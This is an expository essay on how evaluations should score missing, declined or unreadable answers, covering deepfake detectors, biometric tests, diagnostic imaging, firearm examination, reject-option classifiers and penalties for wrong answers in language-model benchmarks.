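NIST's Open Media Forensics Challenge, the public successor to the MediFor tests, required a confidence score for every file in its image and video manipulation tasks. *Open Media Forensics Challenge 2022 Evaluation Plan* (Guan, Lee and Diduch, 2022) kept the codes for processed files, system failures and invalid output but dropped all the opt-out codes. On the challenge website, NIST still asked teams for their "OptOut Criteria", apparently a leftover from the earlier rules.

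The leaderboards show AUC and detection rate but no response rate. One entry for image manipulation has an AUC of exactly 0.5 and a detection rate of exactly 0.05 at 5% false alarms, which is the result of giving every image the same score. The entry is named "testIMDL", so it was probably a trial upload. But a detector that failed on every file and returned 0 each time would have produced the same row.

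### Commercial detectors and 2026 practice

Incode, the identity-check tool that rejects images without a usable face, does roughly what NIST asked of specialised tools. But its published results leave out an important figure, the response rate.

It can be partly reconstructed. Besides the accuracy of 91.07%, Lin and colleagues report that Incode passed 2.56% of fakes as real. The collection has 200 fake images and 32 real ones. If both percentages refer to the same accepted images, only three combinations fit:

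| Images accepted | Fake | Real | Response rate | Accuracy of always answering "fake" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 | 39 | 17 | 24% | 69.6% |
| 168 | 156 | 12 | 72% | 92.9% |
| 224 | 195 | 29 | 97% | 87.1% |

The first row is unlikely because it would mean that Incode caught 38 of 39 fakes and cleared 13 of 17 real images. If its scores and verdicts agree, that implies an AUC of at least 74%, but the reported AUC is 52.7%. That leaves a response rate of 72% or 97%. Incode was more accurate than a program that labels everything fake if the rate was 97%, but less accurate if it was 72%. Readers could tell which rate is correct if the results table had a column for it.

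Selvarajan, Verma and colleagues (2026) are more careful about this in *Benchmarking Neural Defend ARCAS 1B*. They work for Neural Defend and are testing the company's own detector. They keep what they call coverage accounting separate from the error count, so an image without a score counts as neither correct nor incorrect, and they report how many images had no score and why.

The official list for WildFake, one of the seven benchmarks, has 714,156 images. The public release was missing 53,140 of these, and another 81 could not be decoded, which left 660,935 with scores. The response rate is therefore 99.99% of the available images, or 92.5% of the official list.

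With these counts, readers can work out how much the excluded images could affect the result. The 81 undecodable images could change the accuracy on the available files by about 0.01 percentage points at most. The missing images are a bigger concern because, together with those 81, they make up 7.5% of the official list. They also seem to come from a single source of real images, so their absence changed the balance between real and fake. The detector did not cause these problems, so counting the missing images as errors would have understated its accuracy.

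### Ranking systems by two numbers

One objection to reporting accuracy and coverage separately is that two numbers don't produce a ranking. A table that lists both doesn't help a buyer choose between a system with 90% accuracy at 80% coverage and one with 95% accuracy at 60% coverage.

Some pairs of systems can still be ranked. One system *dominates* another if it is at least as good on both coverage and accuracy and better on one of them. On NIST's chart, a dominated system has another system above it, to its right, or both. A buyer can usually drop the dominated systems and choose among the rest based on how many unanswered files they can tolerate.

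Even dominance can mislead, though, because each system's accuracy comes from a different set of files. Take an invented test with 600 easy files and 400 hard ones:

| | Easy files | Hard files | All answered files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 570 of 600 (95%) | 150 of 200 (75%) | 720 of 800 (90%) |
| Detector B | 294 of 300 (98%) | 320 of 400 (80%) | 614 of 700 (88%) |

Detector B is more accurate than detector A on both easy and hard files, but it answered more of the hard ones, which pulls its overall accuracy below A's. Since A also has higher coverage, it appears to be better on both measures.

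Comparing the two detectors on the files that both answered fixes this. There are 500 of these, 300 easy and 200 hard. If each detector keeps its accuracy for each type, A gets 435 right, or 87%, and B gets 454, or 91%. Neither detector gains from avoiding difficult files. The comparison should appear next to the coverage figures, since it leaves out files that only one detector answered.

Comparing systems only on the files they all answered works less well when there are many systems. If ten detectors each answer 80% of the files and skip independently, they have only about 11% of the files in common. A single narrow specialist can also shrink the shared set this much. In the 2017 test, a set shared by all 16 opt-in systems could have contained at most about 3% of the images. Comparing two systems at a time keeps more files, but each pair then has its own test set, so A can beat B, B can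 beat C and C can beat A.

A *minimum-coverage rule* avoids this problem by ranking systems on selective accuracy only if they answered at least a set share of the files, such as 80%. This excludes the detector that answers only the 100 files it is most confident about. But a detector that could answer every file now gains by declining the 20% it is least certain about. The rule also excludes the tools for which NIST designed the opt-in protocol. An 80% minimum in 2017 would have kept nine of the 16 systems and removed the Binghamton tool.

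The minimum would make more sense if it applied only within a tool's declared scope. A face-based detector might have to answer 95% of the images in which the evaluator sees a usable face, and its developers would report its coverage of the whole test separately. Declining to judge the flag would then not lower its ranking, but failing often on clear portraits would disqualify it. Whoever runs the test has to set both the scope and the minimum before seeing any scores, because otherwise they could choose the winner by adjusting the rule. Cascone and colleagues took a similar precaution in their study of silent speakers by limiting one analysis of false positives to the combinations of detector and dataset that met a criterion set in advance.

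## The case for counting every missing answer as an error

A user who sends a video to a detector wants to know whether it is fake. If the detector returns nothing, the user still doesn't know, whatever the reason. Documentation saying that the tool only handles faces doesn't help an editor who has to decide this afternoon whether to run a protest video. Supporters of strict scoring therefore count every missing answer as an error, even when the input is outside the system's declared scope.

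Strict accuracy is the share of all inputs that the system answers correctly. It equals coverage times selective accuracy, or *c·a*, which for the example detector is 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%.

Skipping files cannot raise strict accuracy, because the denominator includes every file. Withholding a correct answer lowers the score, and withholding a wrong one leaves it unchanged. The detector that answers only the 100 files out of 1,000 that it is most sure of, and gets 99 right, has a strict accuracy of 9.9%. A detector that crashes on every file gets zero, but the coin rule gives it 50%.

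Strict accuracy, *c·a*, is also a lower bound on filled accuracy, which is the result if a later fallback is wrong on every skipped file. A fallback that is right on every skipped file gives the upper bound, *c·a* + (1 − *c*). In the example, the range is 72% to 92%. To get a lower bound for AUC, the scorer can give each skipped fake the lowest possible score and each skipped real file the highest. Every pair that includes a skipped file is then ranked in the wrong order, and the AUC falls to *c*²A. For the example detector that is 0.61, compared with 0.92 when each missing score becomes 0.5.

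### Faces that produce no template

Biometric testing has long dealt with missing answers. A face recognition system turns a photo into a *template*, a compact record of facial features, and compares two templates to get a similarity score. It declares a match if the score reaches a threshold. Some photos yield no usable template.

ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021), the international standard, distinguishes two kinds of failure. A *failure to enrol* means that the system could not create and store a usable reference for a person. A *failure to acquire* means that a later attempt produced no features fit for comparison, perhaps because of an injured finger, a failed capture or a sample below the system's quality limit.

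Developers can set that quality limit where they like. ISO/IEC note that stricter requirements at enrolment increase the failures but improve the matching, so a developer could make a matcher look better by turning more people away. To prevent this, the standard uses two sets of error rates. The *false non-match rate* (FNMR) and *false match rate* (FMR) describe the comparison alone and exclude failures. The *false reject rate* (FRR) and *false accept rate* (FAR) describe the whole system and include them. If FTA is the failure-to-acquire rate and each user gets one attempt, then

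FRR = FTA + (1 − FTA) × FNMR

FAR = (1 − FTA) × FMR

To compare systems that enrol different shares of people, testers can also add the failure-to-enrol rate, FTE. The *generalized false reject rate* is then

FTE + (1 − FTE) × FTA + (1 − FTE) × (1 − FTA) × FNMR

Suppose a system fails to enrol 2% of people, fails to acquire 3% of later samples and wrongly rejects 1% of the comparisons it completes. The formula gives 2% + 2.94% + 0.95%, or about 5.9%. Printing only the 1% in a brochure would leave out about five-sixths of the cases where a legitimate user gets no match.

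A failed template counts as a missed match because the standard's formulas assume that the system accepts a person only after a successful capture and a match. If the camera at a door fails, an employee stays outside, which is a false rejection. An impostor also stays outside, which is the correct result. If the system instead flipped a coin for the 3% of samples it couldn't acquire, the coin flips alone would admit 1.5% of impostors. That is 150 times as many as the matcher admits at a false match rate of 0.01%, a common setting in NIST's tests.

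The biometric rule is less harsh than strict accuracy because it treats each failure as a "no match", which is an error only when the person is a genuine user. A scanner that failed on everybody would have a false reject rate of 100% and a false accept rate of zero, so a buyer has to see both rates.

NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) applies the same rule. It gives a low similarity score to any comparison that involves a failed template, which raises the rate of missed matches and lowers the rate of false matches. It treats crashes and deliberate refusals the same way. Some algorithms don't report their failures, so NIST also counts a template as failed if its size is less than 0.3 times the algorithm's median template size.

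The later rules fix the number. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2023), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing*, require the matcher to accept even an empty template. If either template is the result of a failure, the matcher must return a score of −1 together with an error code. Valid scores cannot be negative, so −1 is below any threshold a user could set. (The same rules cover iris recognition, where a lower score means a closer match. There a −1 taken at face value would be the best match possible, so the scorer has to read the error code.)

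Whether failures count as errors can greatly change an algorithm's ranking. In the 2020 results, the algorithm cuhkee-001 ranked sixth on visa photos, missing 0.45% of matches at a false match rate of one in a million. On "wild" photos, with odd angles and hands or hair over faces, it missed 14.9% and ranked 162nd. But it had failed to make a template for 12.8% of those photos. If these failures caused misses in at least 12.8% of the comparisons, it missed no more than about 2.5% of the rest, while the top-ranked algorithm missed 2.7% of all comparisons. Leaving out the failures might therefore have put cuhkee-001 first, even though its own failures would have determined which photos it was scored on.

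### Scans that nobody can read

In medicine, the best-studied case is coronary CT angiography, a scan doctors use to look for narrowed heart arteries. Researchers check its results against conventional angiography, which requires a catheter. Calcium in an artery wall can make part of the scan unreadable.

The usual table for a diagnostic test has two rows, positive and negative, and two columns, diseased and healthy. It has no row for unreadable scans, so many studies drop the patients who had them. A 3×2 table adds that row. Under the *intention to diagnose* rule, an unreadable scan counts as a false negative if the patient has the disease and as a false positive if not. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* recommends the extra row and the rule, because a study that leaves out unclear cases may contain only the extremes.

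Schuetz and colleagues introduced this approach for heart scans in a 2012 meta-analysis. Of the 120 eligible studies they found, only 26, with 2,298 patients, reported enough to fill in both tables. *Sensitivity*, the share of diseased patients whom the test identifies, was 98.2% when unreadable scans were excluded and 92.7% when they were included. Including them also made a positive result weaker evidence of disease. It was 9.1 times as likely in a diseased patient as in a healthy one when unreadable scans were excluded, but only 4.4 times as likely when they were included.

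*A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects* (Ma, Suri and Chu, 2014) reanalysed the same 26 studies under several rules, with a slightly different statistical model. *Specificity* is the share of healthy patients who test negative, and the last column shows the share of negative results that were correct.

| Unreadable scans count as | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision | Correct negatives |
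|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (excluded) | 98.0% | 87.4% | 88.4% | 97.8% |
| Positive | 98.1% | 75.9% | 78.9% | 97.8% |
| Negative | 91.7% | 89.0% | 88.4% | 92.1% |
| Always wrong | 91.7% | 76.2% | 78.0% | 90.9% |

The last row combines the low sensitivity of one fallback with the low specificity of the other. No hospital could produce this row in practice. If doctors send every patient with an unreadable scan for a catheter examination, they miss no disease in that group, and if they send them all home, they raise no false alarms. The rule therefore gives a lower bound on sensitivity and specificity. *Diagnosis of obstructive coronary artery disease using computed tomography angiography*, a later meta-analysis that applies the rule, calls it a worst-case scenario.

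Ma and colleagues object that the rule understates the test's accuracy. They assume that the chance of an unreadable scan may depend on whether the patient is ill, but not on what a readable scan would have shown. Under that assumption, dropping the unreadable scans gives correct estimates of sensitivity and specificity. They simulated 5,000 meta-analyses with a true sensitivity of 70% and a tenth of the results missing. Dropping the missing results gave almost exactly the right sensitivity, while intention to diagnose underestimated it by 12.6% in relative terms.

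Most of that gap comes from the tenth of scans that the test cannot read. If a test can read nine scans in ten and finds 70% of the disease on those, it finds 63% of the disease among all the patients who arrive. Both figures are correct, but a radiologist reading a clear scan needs the first, while a hospital deciding whether to buy the scanner needs the second or something near it. The assumption is also doubtful for heart scans, since calcium makes some arteries unreadable and probably makes others hard to read.

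The strict figures also show the effect of old equipment. In *The effectiveness of coronary computed tomography angiography and functional testing*, a 2024 meta-analysis, nearly half the patients came from studies that used scanners with fewer than 64 detector rows. These studies supplied most of the unreadable results, which lowered the pooled sensitivity and specificity. If the researchers had excluded the unreadable scans, the older machines would have looked better than they were. CT still did better than the exercise tests and nuclear scans in the comparison.

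Studies that include unreadable results don't always count them as errors. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Coronary CT Angiography* (2025) examined 285 vessels in candidates for a heart valve replacement, and 78 of them were unreadable. Including these reduced accuracy from 87% to 66% and precision from 56% to 27%, but the share of negative results that were correct stayed at 95%. That share would have dropped if any diseased vessels among the 78 had been counted as negative. All the figures fit if the researchers counted every unreadable vessel as diseased, and if eight or nine of the 78 really were. Counting all 78 as errors would have given an accuracy of about 63%. With more than a quarter of the vessels unreadable, the rule for counting them needs to appear next to the result.

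The strict rule seems most natural where the attempt itself is a burden. *Diagnostic accuracy of percutaneous transthoracic needle biopsy among peripheral pulmonary lesions* (2024) applies it to lung biopsies that yield too little tissue, after which the patient has had a needle through the chest wall and still has no diagnosis.

IDx-DR reads photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and gives a result without a doctor. In their 2018 trial in primary care clinics, Abràmoff and colleagues made the share of patients with a gradable result a separate endpoint from accuracy. The system gave a result for 819 of the 852 participants who had a reference diagnosis (96.1%). For those 819, its sensitivity was 87.2%, against a target of 85%, and its specificity was 90.7%, against a target of 82.5%. If it failed equally often on people with and without the disease, its strict sensitivity, which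 counts missing results as errors, was 0.961 × 0.872, or about 83.8%, which is below the target. Its strict specificity would still have passed. Whether the 33 ungradable patients should decide if the system passes depends on what happens to them next, because a patient referred to an eye specialist is much better off than one sent home with a false all-clear.

### "Inconclusive" in firearm examination

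Firearm examiners compare the marks on fired bullets or cartridge cases to judge whether they came from the same gun. They can answer "identification", "elimination" or "inconclusive". How to count inconclusive answers is disputed, because courts hear the resulting error rates.

Dror and Scurich, in *(Mis)use of scientific measurements in forensic science* (2020), argue that studies hide errors when they never count "inconclusive" as wrong. An examiner who gave that answer every time would have an error rate of zero. Examiners who know they are being tested also have a reason to use it on difficult items. However, Dror and Scurich would count "inconclusive" as an error only when the marks contain enough information to decide, because some marks are too poor to support a conclusion and "inconclusive" is then the right answer.

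Hofmann, Carriquiry and Vanderplas, in *Treatment of Inconclusives in the AFTE Range of Conclusions* (2020), compare the ways in which studies count these answers. One of the studies they revisit is a test of 218 examiners that Baldwin and colleagues published in 2014. On 2,178 comparisons of cartridge cases from different guns, the examiners made 1,421 eliminations and 22 false identifications, and called 735 inconclusive. On 1,090 comparisons from the same gun, they made 1,075 identifications and 4 false eliminations, and called only 11 inconclusive. The error rates under four rules are:

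| "Inconclusive" counts as | Different guns | Same gun |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (excluded) | 22 of 1,443 = 1.5% | 4 of 1,079 = 0.4% |
| Correct | 22 of 2,178 = 1.0% | 4 of 1,090 = 0.4% |
| Elimination | 22 of 2,178 = 1.0% | 15 of 1,090 = 1.4% |
| Error | 757 of 2,178 = 34.8% | 15 of 1,090 = 1.4% |

When a cartridge case was fired from a different gun, the same answers from the same examiners can give an error rate of 1% or 35%, depending on how they are scored. Neither figure is much use to a juror without the other. The 1% is the chance that an examiner wrongly links the cartridge case to the gun, which an innocent defendant has most reason to fear. The 35% is the chance that an examiner fails to rule the gun out, which also matters to a defendant whose gun was not used.

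Hofmann and colleagues point out an imbalance between the columns. The examiners answered "inconclusive" for a third of the comparisons from different guns, but for only 1% of those from the same gun. Some laboratories don't allow an elimination when two guns share the same general features, such as calibre and rifling, so part of the imbalance may come from policy. Strict scoring would count those cases as the examiners' errors. It would still show that the procedure as a whole often fails to rule out a gun that didn't fire the shot, which can't be seen from the 1.0% figure.

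### The incentive to guess

The main objection to strict scoring is that it gives a null prediction the same score as a confident mistake, which is zero. A random guess is sometimes right, so anyone who trains or tunes a system for strict accuracy has a reason to make it guess every time.

The developer of the example detector could program it to flip a coin for each file it would otherwise skip. Strict accuracy would rise from 72% to about 82%, and reported coverage from 80% to 100%. But wrong verdicts would also rise from 80 to about 180, so a rule meant to protect users would have made the product worse.

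Publishing coverage does not prevent this, since guesses raise coverage too. *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) reports strict accuracy for language models next to the share of valid outputs, and a model that named a random label whenever it had no answer would improve on both. Its selective accuracy would get worse, as it would for the example detector, which would drop from 90% to 82%, but a reader who sees only the new figures can't know that selective accuracy used to be higher.

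Developers tune their systems to whatever measure buyers use, so supporters of strict scoring have a weak defence if they say it is meant for judging finished systems and not for training them. It would help if the organisers planted files in the test that no system can judge, such as an empty file or a page of prose renamed as a .jpg. They could then disqualify any system that returns "fake" or "real" for these files, because it is guessing. But planted files don't catch a face-based tool that guesses only on pictures without faces, since other detectors can legitimately judge those.

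Biometric tests discourage guessing more effectively by measuring false matches and false non-matches separately and comparing systems at a fixed rate of false matches. If a system flipped a coin whenever it failed to create a template, it would produce so many false matches that the developer would have to raise the match threshold to stay at that rate, and the system would then reject more genuine users.

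The same arrangement would work for deepfake detectors. Suppose a test allows false positives on at most 1% of all real files and ranks detectors by the share of all fakes they catch, counting skipped fakes as missed. The example detector wrongly flags 4 of the 500 real files, or 0.8%, and catches 324 of the 500 fakes, or 64.8%. Flipping a coin for each skipped file would catch more fakes but raise the detector's false positive rate to 10.8%, far over the limit.

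Under this rule, guessing "fake" no longer raises a detector's score, but answering "real" for every unreadable file doesn't lower it. A detector that does so gets the same 64.8% and 0.8% as one that returns a null, and its users will take the unreadable fakes for genuine. To reward detectors for returning a null, the test would have to penalize a null less than a wrong "real".

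## The case for setting a price on wrong answers and on declining

Exams with negative marking already treat a wrong answer as worse than a blank. The thinking behind them is that the choice between guessing and declining depends on how bad each outcome would be. Someone who sorts thousands of old clips into two rough piles loses little by a bad guess. A newspaper that is about to call a politician's video a fake would much rather have no verdict than a wrong one. Supporters of this view want whoever runs the test or the product to put a number on how bad each outcome is, because those numbers determine when the system should answer.

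### The break-even penalty

Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, a blank scores 0 and a wrong answer loses *p* points. A blind guess among K options is right with probability 1/K, so its expected score is

1/K − *p* × (K − 1)/K

This is zero when *p* = 1/(K − 1), so at that penalty a blind guess scores the same on average as a blank. The break-even penalty is 1 point with two labels, a third of a point with four options, and a ninth of a point with the ten options of most MMLU-Pro questions. Blind guessing scores better on average than leaving a blank only when the penalty is below break-even.

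The example detector from earlier got 720 files right and 80 wrong, and skipped 200. If it flips a coin for each skipped file, it will get about 820 right and 180 wrong.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Score with nulls | Expected score with coin flips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 720 | 820 |
| 1 | 640 | 640 |
| 3 | 480 | 280 |
| 9 | 0 | −800 |

At a penalty of 1, guessing and declining score the same on average, but guessing makes the score vary. Each coin flip gains or loses a point, so the total over 200 flips has a standard deviation of √200, or about 14 points. A developer who can enter the test several times and keep the best result would therefore still prefer to guess. Organisers who want nulls should set the penalty well above the break-even point. At a penalty of 3, guessing lowers this detector's score by an average of 200 points.

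The break-even penalty only cancels the gain from blind guesses. A student who can rule out one of four options has a one-in-three chance with the rest, and at a penalty of a third still gains a ninth of a point on average by guessing. In general, an answer with probability *q* of being right has an expected score of *q* − *p*(1 − *q*), which is positive when

*q* > *p*/(1 + *p*)

So a system should answer only when its confidence is above 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9. The example detector is right on exactly 90% of the files it answers, so it scores zero at a penalty of 9, the same as a program that declines everything.

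### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow worked on this problem in 1957, for machines that read printed characters. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, then described the general relation between errors and rejections. In the simplest version, a right answer costs nothing, a wrong one costs 1, and declining costs *d*. If the most likely label has probability *q*, giving that label costs 1 − *q* on average. The system should therefore decline when 1 − *q* is greater than *d*, or in other words when

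*q* < 1 − *d*

If the loss from declining is a fifth of the loss from an error, the system should answer only when it is at least 80% sure. Negative marking, which deducts *p* points for a wrong answer, applies the same rule. A blank scores 1 point less than a right answer and a wrong answer scores 1 + *p* less, so the ratio of the two losses is *d* = 1/(1 + *p*). If *p* is 3, *d* is a quarter.

*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* describes a more general version in which different errors can carry different penalties. For example, calling a real video fake can have one penalty and missing a fake another. The system declines when the expected penalty for its best answer exceeds the penalty for declining.

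For any given error rate, Chow's rule rejects as few inputs as possible. Inputs at the threshold have an error probability of exactly *d*, so a developer who knows the reject rate at every threshold can add up these probabilities to get the error rate without any labelled examples.

All of this assumes that the probabilities are correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors. It proposes a separate threshold for each class, which did better on remote-sensing images. If a deepfake detector reported 99% confidence for nearly everything, Chow's rule would accept nearly all of its answers, however often they were wrong.

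### When the base rate is all there is

A detector that cannot read a file has no probability based on its content. The only figure it can put into Chow's rule is the base rate of fakes, π, which the developer has to supply. The expected penalty is then (1 − π) times the penalty for a false positive if it answers "fake", and π times the penalty for a missed fake if it answers "real".

As an invented example, the price might be 10 for a false positive, 50 for a missed fake and 2 for declining, perhaps because a person then has to look at the file.

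| Policy for unreadable files | 1% fake | 50% fake | 86% fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer "fake" | 9.90 | 5.00 | 1.40 |
| Answer "real" | 0.50 | 25.00 | 43.00 |
| Flip a coin | 5.20 | 15.00 | 22.20 |
| Decline | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Whatever the penalties, flipping a coin never does better than choosing the answer with the lower expected penalty. The coin's expected penalty is the average of those for answering "fake" and answering "real", and an average cannot be lower than the smaller of its two parts. The same holds for a weighted coin, which gives a weighted average. The coin ties only when both answers have the same expected penalty.

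Declining carries a penalty of 2 whatever the mix of files, so it protects against an unknown mix as well as a fair coin does. With these penalties, the lowest expected penalty a weighted coin can guarantee for every mix is about 8.3.

With these penalties, the best policy depends on the share of files that are fake. If it is below 4%, answering "real" every time incurs a lower average penalty than declining. At 1%, the penalty is a quarter as large. If more than 80% of files are fake, answering "fake" every time incurs the lowest average penalty.

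The relevant base rate is the share of fakes among the skipped files, which may differ from the overall share. If fakes are five times as likely as real files to crash the detector, a 1% base rate overall becomes 4.8% among the skipped files, and declining is again the better choice. Forgers could raise that rate further, because once they learn that unreadable files pass as real, they have a reason to make theirs unreadable.

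When a detector answers "real" without reading the file, the answer still looks like a finding, a problem the table leaves out. Suppose the example detector receives 100,000 uploads, 1% of them fake, and calls everything it skips real. About 0.19% of its "real" verdicts are wrong among the files it processed, compared with 1% among those it skipped. A site could keep these default answers separate from findings by publishing the unreadable files but recording a null for each, since it can publish a file without calling it real.

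### Risk-coverage curves

Few developers know how heavily their users weigh a wrong answer against a declined one, but they can use a *risk-coverage curve* to show how the error rate changes as the system declines more often. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) defines the curve's two axes as coverage and *selective risk*, which for ordinary right-or-wrong scoring is the error rate on the answered inputs. To draw the curve, the evaluator sorts the answers by the system's confidence and raises the confidence required to answer step by step.

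Suppose the example detector can also run at two stricter thresholds, with the invented results below. The last four columns give its score at different penalties.

| Files answered | Wrong | Selective risk | *p* = 1 | *p* = 3 | *p* = 9 | *p* = 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 80 | 10% | **640** | 480 | 0 | −800 |
| 600 | 24 | 4% | 552 | **504** | **360** | 120 |
| 400 | 6 | 1.5% | 388 | 376 | 340 | **280** |

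Each user can pick the row that suits their penalty. The curve stops at 800 files because the detector has no confidence score for the other 200. Using coin flips for those 200 would extend the curve to 1,000 files, at an error rate of about 18%.

Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it, where smaller is better. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) objects that this measure gives far too much weight to a few confident mistakes. If the most confident answer is wrong, the error rate starts at 100% and stays high until many right answers have been added. On a test of 1,000 inputs, a mistake in the most confident answer adds about 11 times as much to the area as a mistake in the 500th most confident.

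Traub and colleagues found a case where this reverses a ranking. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, one method was more accurate than another and better at assigning low confidence to its mistakes, yet the area ranked the other method higher. The better method made 446 mistakes, but four confident ones produced the peaks in the first quarter of its curve. Many of the photographs behind such confident mistakes were ambiguous or mislabelled, so the labels may be partly at fault.

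Their alternative divides the number of wrong answers by all inputs instead of by the answered ones, and then takes the area. A mistake ranked first now counts only about twice as much as one ranked 500th. When Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence measures by the new area instead of the old one, the top three changed on five of six datasets. For a system that declines at random, the new area is half the system's overall error rate. This value is easy to calculate and serves the same purpose as a blind-classifier floor.

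### Stated confidence targets

A prompt can tell a language model how wrong answers and declining will be scored. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proposed this in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* as a remedy for *hallucinations*, plausible false statements that a model presents as fact. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave three different dates, all wrong.

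Kalai and colleagues argue that wrong answers persist partly because developers choose data, training methods and models by benchmark scores, and most benchmarks use strict scoring, which rewards guessing. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, gave partial credit, but "I don't know" could still score lower than a fair answer containing a false statement.

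*Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes adding a *confidence target* to each question. The model is instructed to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, because a mistake loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, a right answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0.

This is the same rule as negative marking, except that the tester chooses the confidence threshold first and calculates the penalty from it. For a threshold of 75%, the 2025 paper lists a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3. The break-even penalty for K options corresponds to a threshold of 1/K.

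Exams have long used penalties of this kind. Kalai and colleagues list India's JEE, NEET and GATE, the AMC mathematics contests in the United States, and earlier versions of the SAT, AP and GRE. These exams state the penalty in the instructions, as tests would under the proposal. An undisclosed penalty favors models that rarely guess if it is high and models that often guess if it is low, whereas a model told the penalty can adjust how often it guesses.

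Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested the idea on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. They added a check to four models in which the model answers twice, judges whether the answers agree, and declines if they don't. The table shows accuracy and the score at a penalty of 1 when the questions did not mention a penalty.

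| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with check | Score at *p* = 1 | Score with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The difference between accuracy and score is the share of wrong answers, which the check cut from 28% to 9% for Gemini 3 Pro. A developer who looks only at accuracy would still reject the check, since it lowered accuracy for all four models.

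Stating the penalty helped even without the check. When the questions mentioned a penalty of 1, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. The models declined more often as the penalty rose, but not nearly often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so always declining would have scored higher.

### Do models respond to the price?

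These models are about a year old. Researchers still disagree about whether language models adjust properly to a stated penalty. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) compares each decision to answer with the best decision given the model's reported confidence. Models kept answering even when the penalty for a mistake was far larger than the reward for a right answer.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports a more favourable result. The experimenters first measured the confidence of Gemma 27B, an open model, and later told it which confidence threshold to apply. How often it declined depended on both its confidence and the threshold. Without a stated threshold, it declined only when its confidence fell below about 39%. The two results are compatible, because a model can decline more often when wrong answers are penalised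 more heavily and still answer too often.

Training might close the gap. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses an equivalent rule, in which a right answer earns 1 − τ and a wrong one loses τ. At a threshold (τ) of 0.85, a right answer earns 0.15 and a wrong one loses 0.85. According to the paper, the rule gives the model an incentive but doesn't ensure that the model can accurately estimate its chance of being right.

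The same scoring treats empty or cut-off replies as errors, while an explicit "IDK" (I don't know) scores zero. At that threshold, a cut-off reply scores 0.85 points lower than an "IDK", which gives developers a strong reason to return a proper null. The rule is also harsh, since a crash loses as many points as a confident falsehood, even though a blank reply at least doesn't mislead readers.

Training one model to follow any confidence target has proved difficult. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) discusses an earlier method that put a randomly drawn target in each training prompt. The model struggled to learn a consistent strategy, and the method's developers blamed the noise from drawing targets across the full range.

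### Benchmarks that penalise wrong answers

The clearest current example is AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. A right answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and a refusal 0, and the net score runs from −100 to 100. Artificial Analysis (2025) said at the launch that a model should never make up facts, but that in other work, such as writing new code, attempts that might fail can be useful. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest score at the time, 4.8, and only three models scored above zero.

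Scores have risen a lot since then. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), which dropped questions that had become too easy, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. It therefore answers about 12% of the questions wrongly and leaves about 9% unanswered or only partly answered. When it doesn't answer correctly, it gives a wrong answer more than half the time.

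Its lead depends on the penalty. With the same answers, Claude Fable 5.2 would score about 43 at a penalty of 3 and about −29 at a penalty of 9. Gemini 4 Carbon answers wrongly in only 4% of the cases in which it doesn't give the right answer. At a penalty of 9, it would come out ahead even if it got just a fifth of the questions right. (Either model might answer differently if the question stated the penalty.)

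Even a low penalty can change the order of the top models. On the earlier version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 67%, but GPT-6 Astra had the highest net score, 44 against 43. The rate of wrong answers among failures is a poor basis for a ranking on its own, because the lowest rate, 1%, was that of MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that presumably declines almost everything.

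Kalai and colleagues worried in 2025 that separate hallucination tests would have little influence while the main benchmarks still rewarded guessing. AA-Omniscience partly addresses this concern, because Artificial Analysis included it in version 4.2 of its Intelligence Index, which combines ten evaluations into one score.

### Different users, different prices

The most common objection is that no single penalty suits everybody. Kalai and colleagues accept this in their 2026 paper. Inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the load limit of a lift, and a penalty of 1, which sets the confidence threshold at 50%, is not right for both. They also concede that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question, so a model that does well with stated penalties may still misjudge the stakes in ordinary use.

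A public leaderboard doesn't have to choose one penalty, though. If it publishes the numbers of right, wrong and missing answers, readers can apply their own penalty and work out where two systems would swap ranks. The example detector gets 720 right and 80 wrong at its usual threshold, and 576 right and 24 wrong at the stricter setting. The stricter setting gives up 144 right answers to avoid 56 wrong ones, so it is better for anyone who sets the penalty above 144/56, or about 2.6.

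For deepfake detectors, the leaderboard should report these counts separately for fake and real files, because a false positive and a missed fake rarely do equal harm. It should also report them at more than one threshold. Otherwise, a detector tested at a cautious setting looks unsuitable for users who would have chosen a less cautious one.

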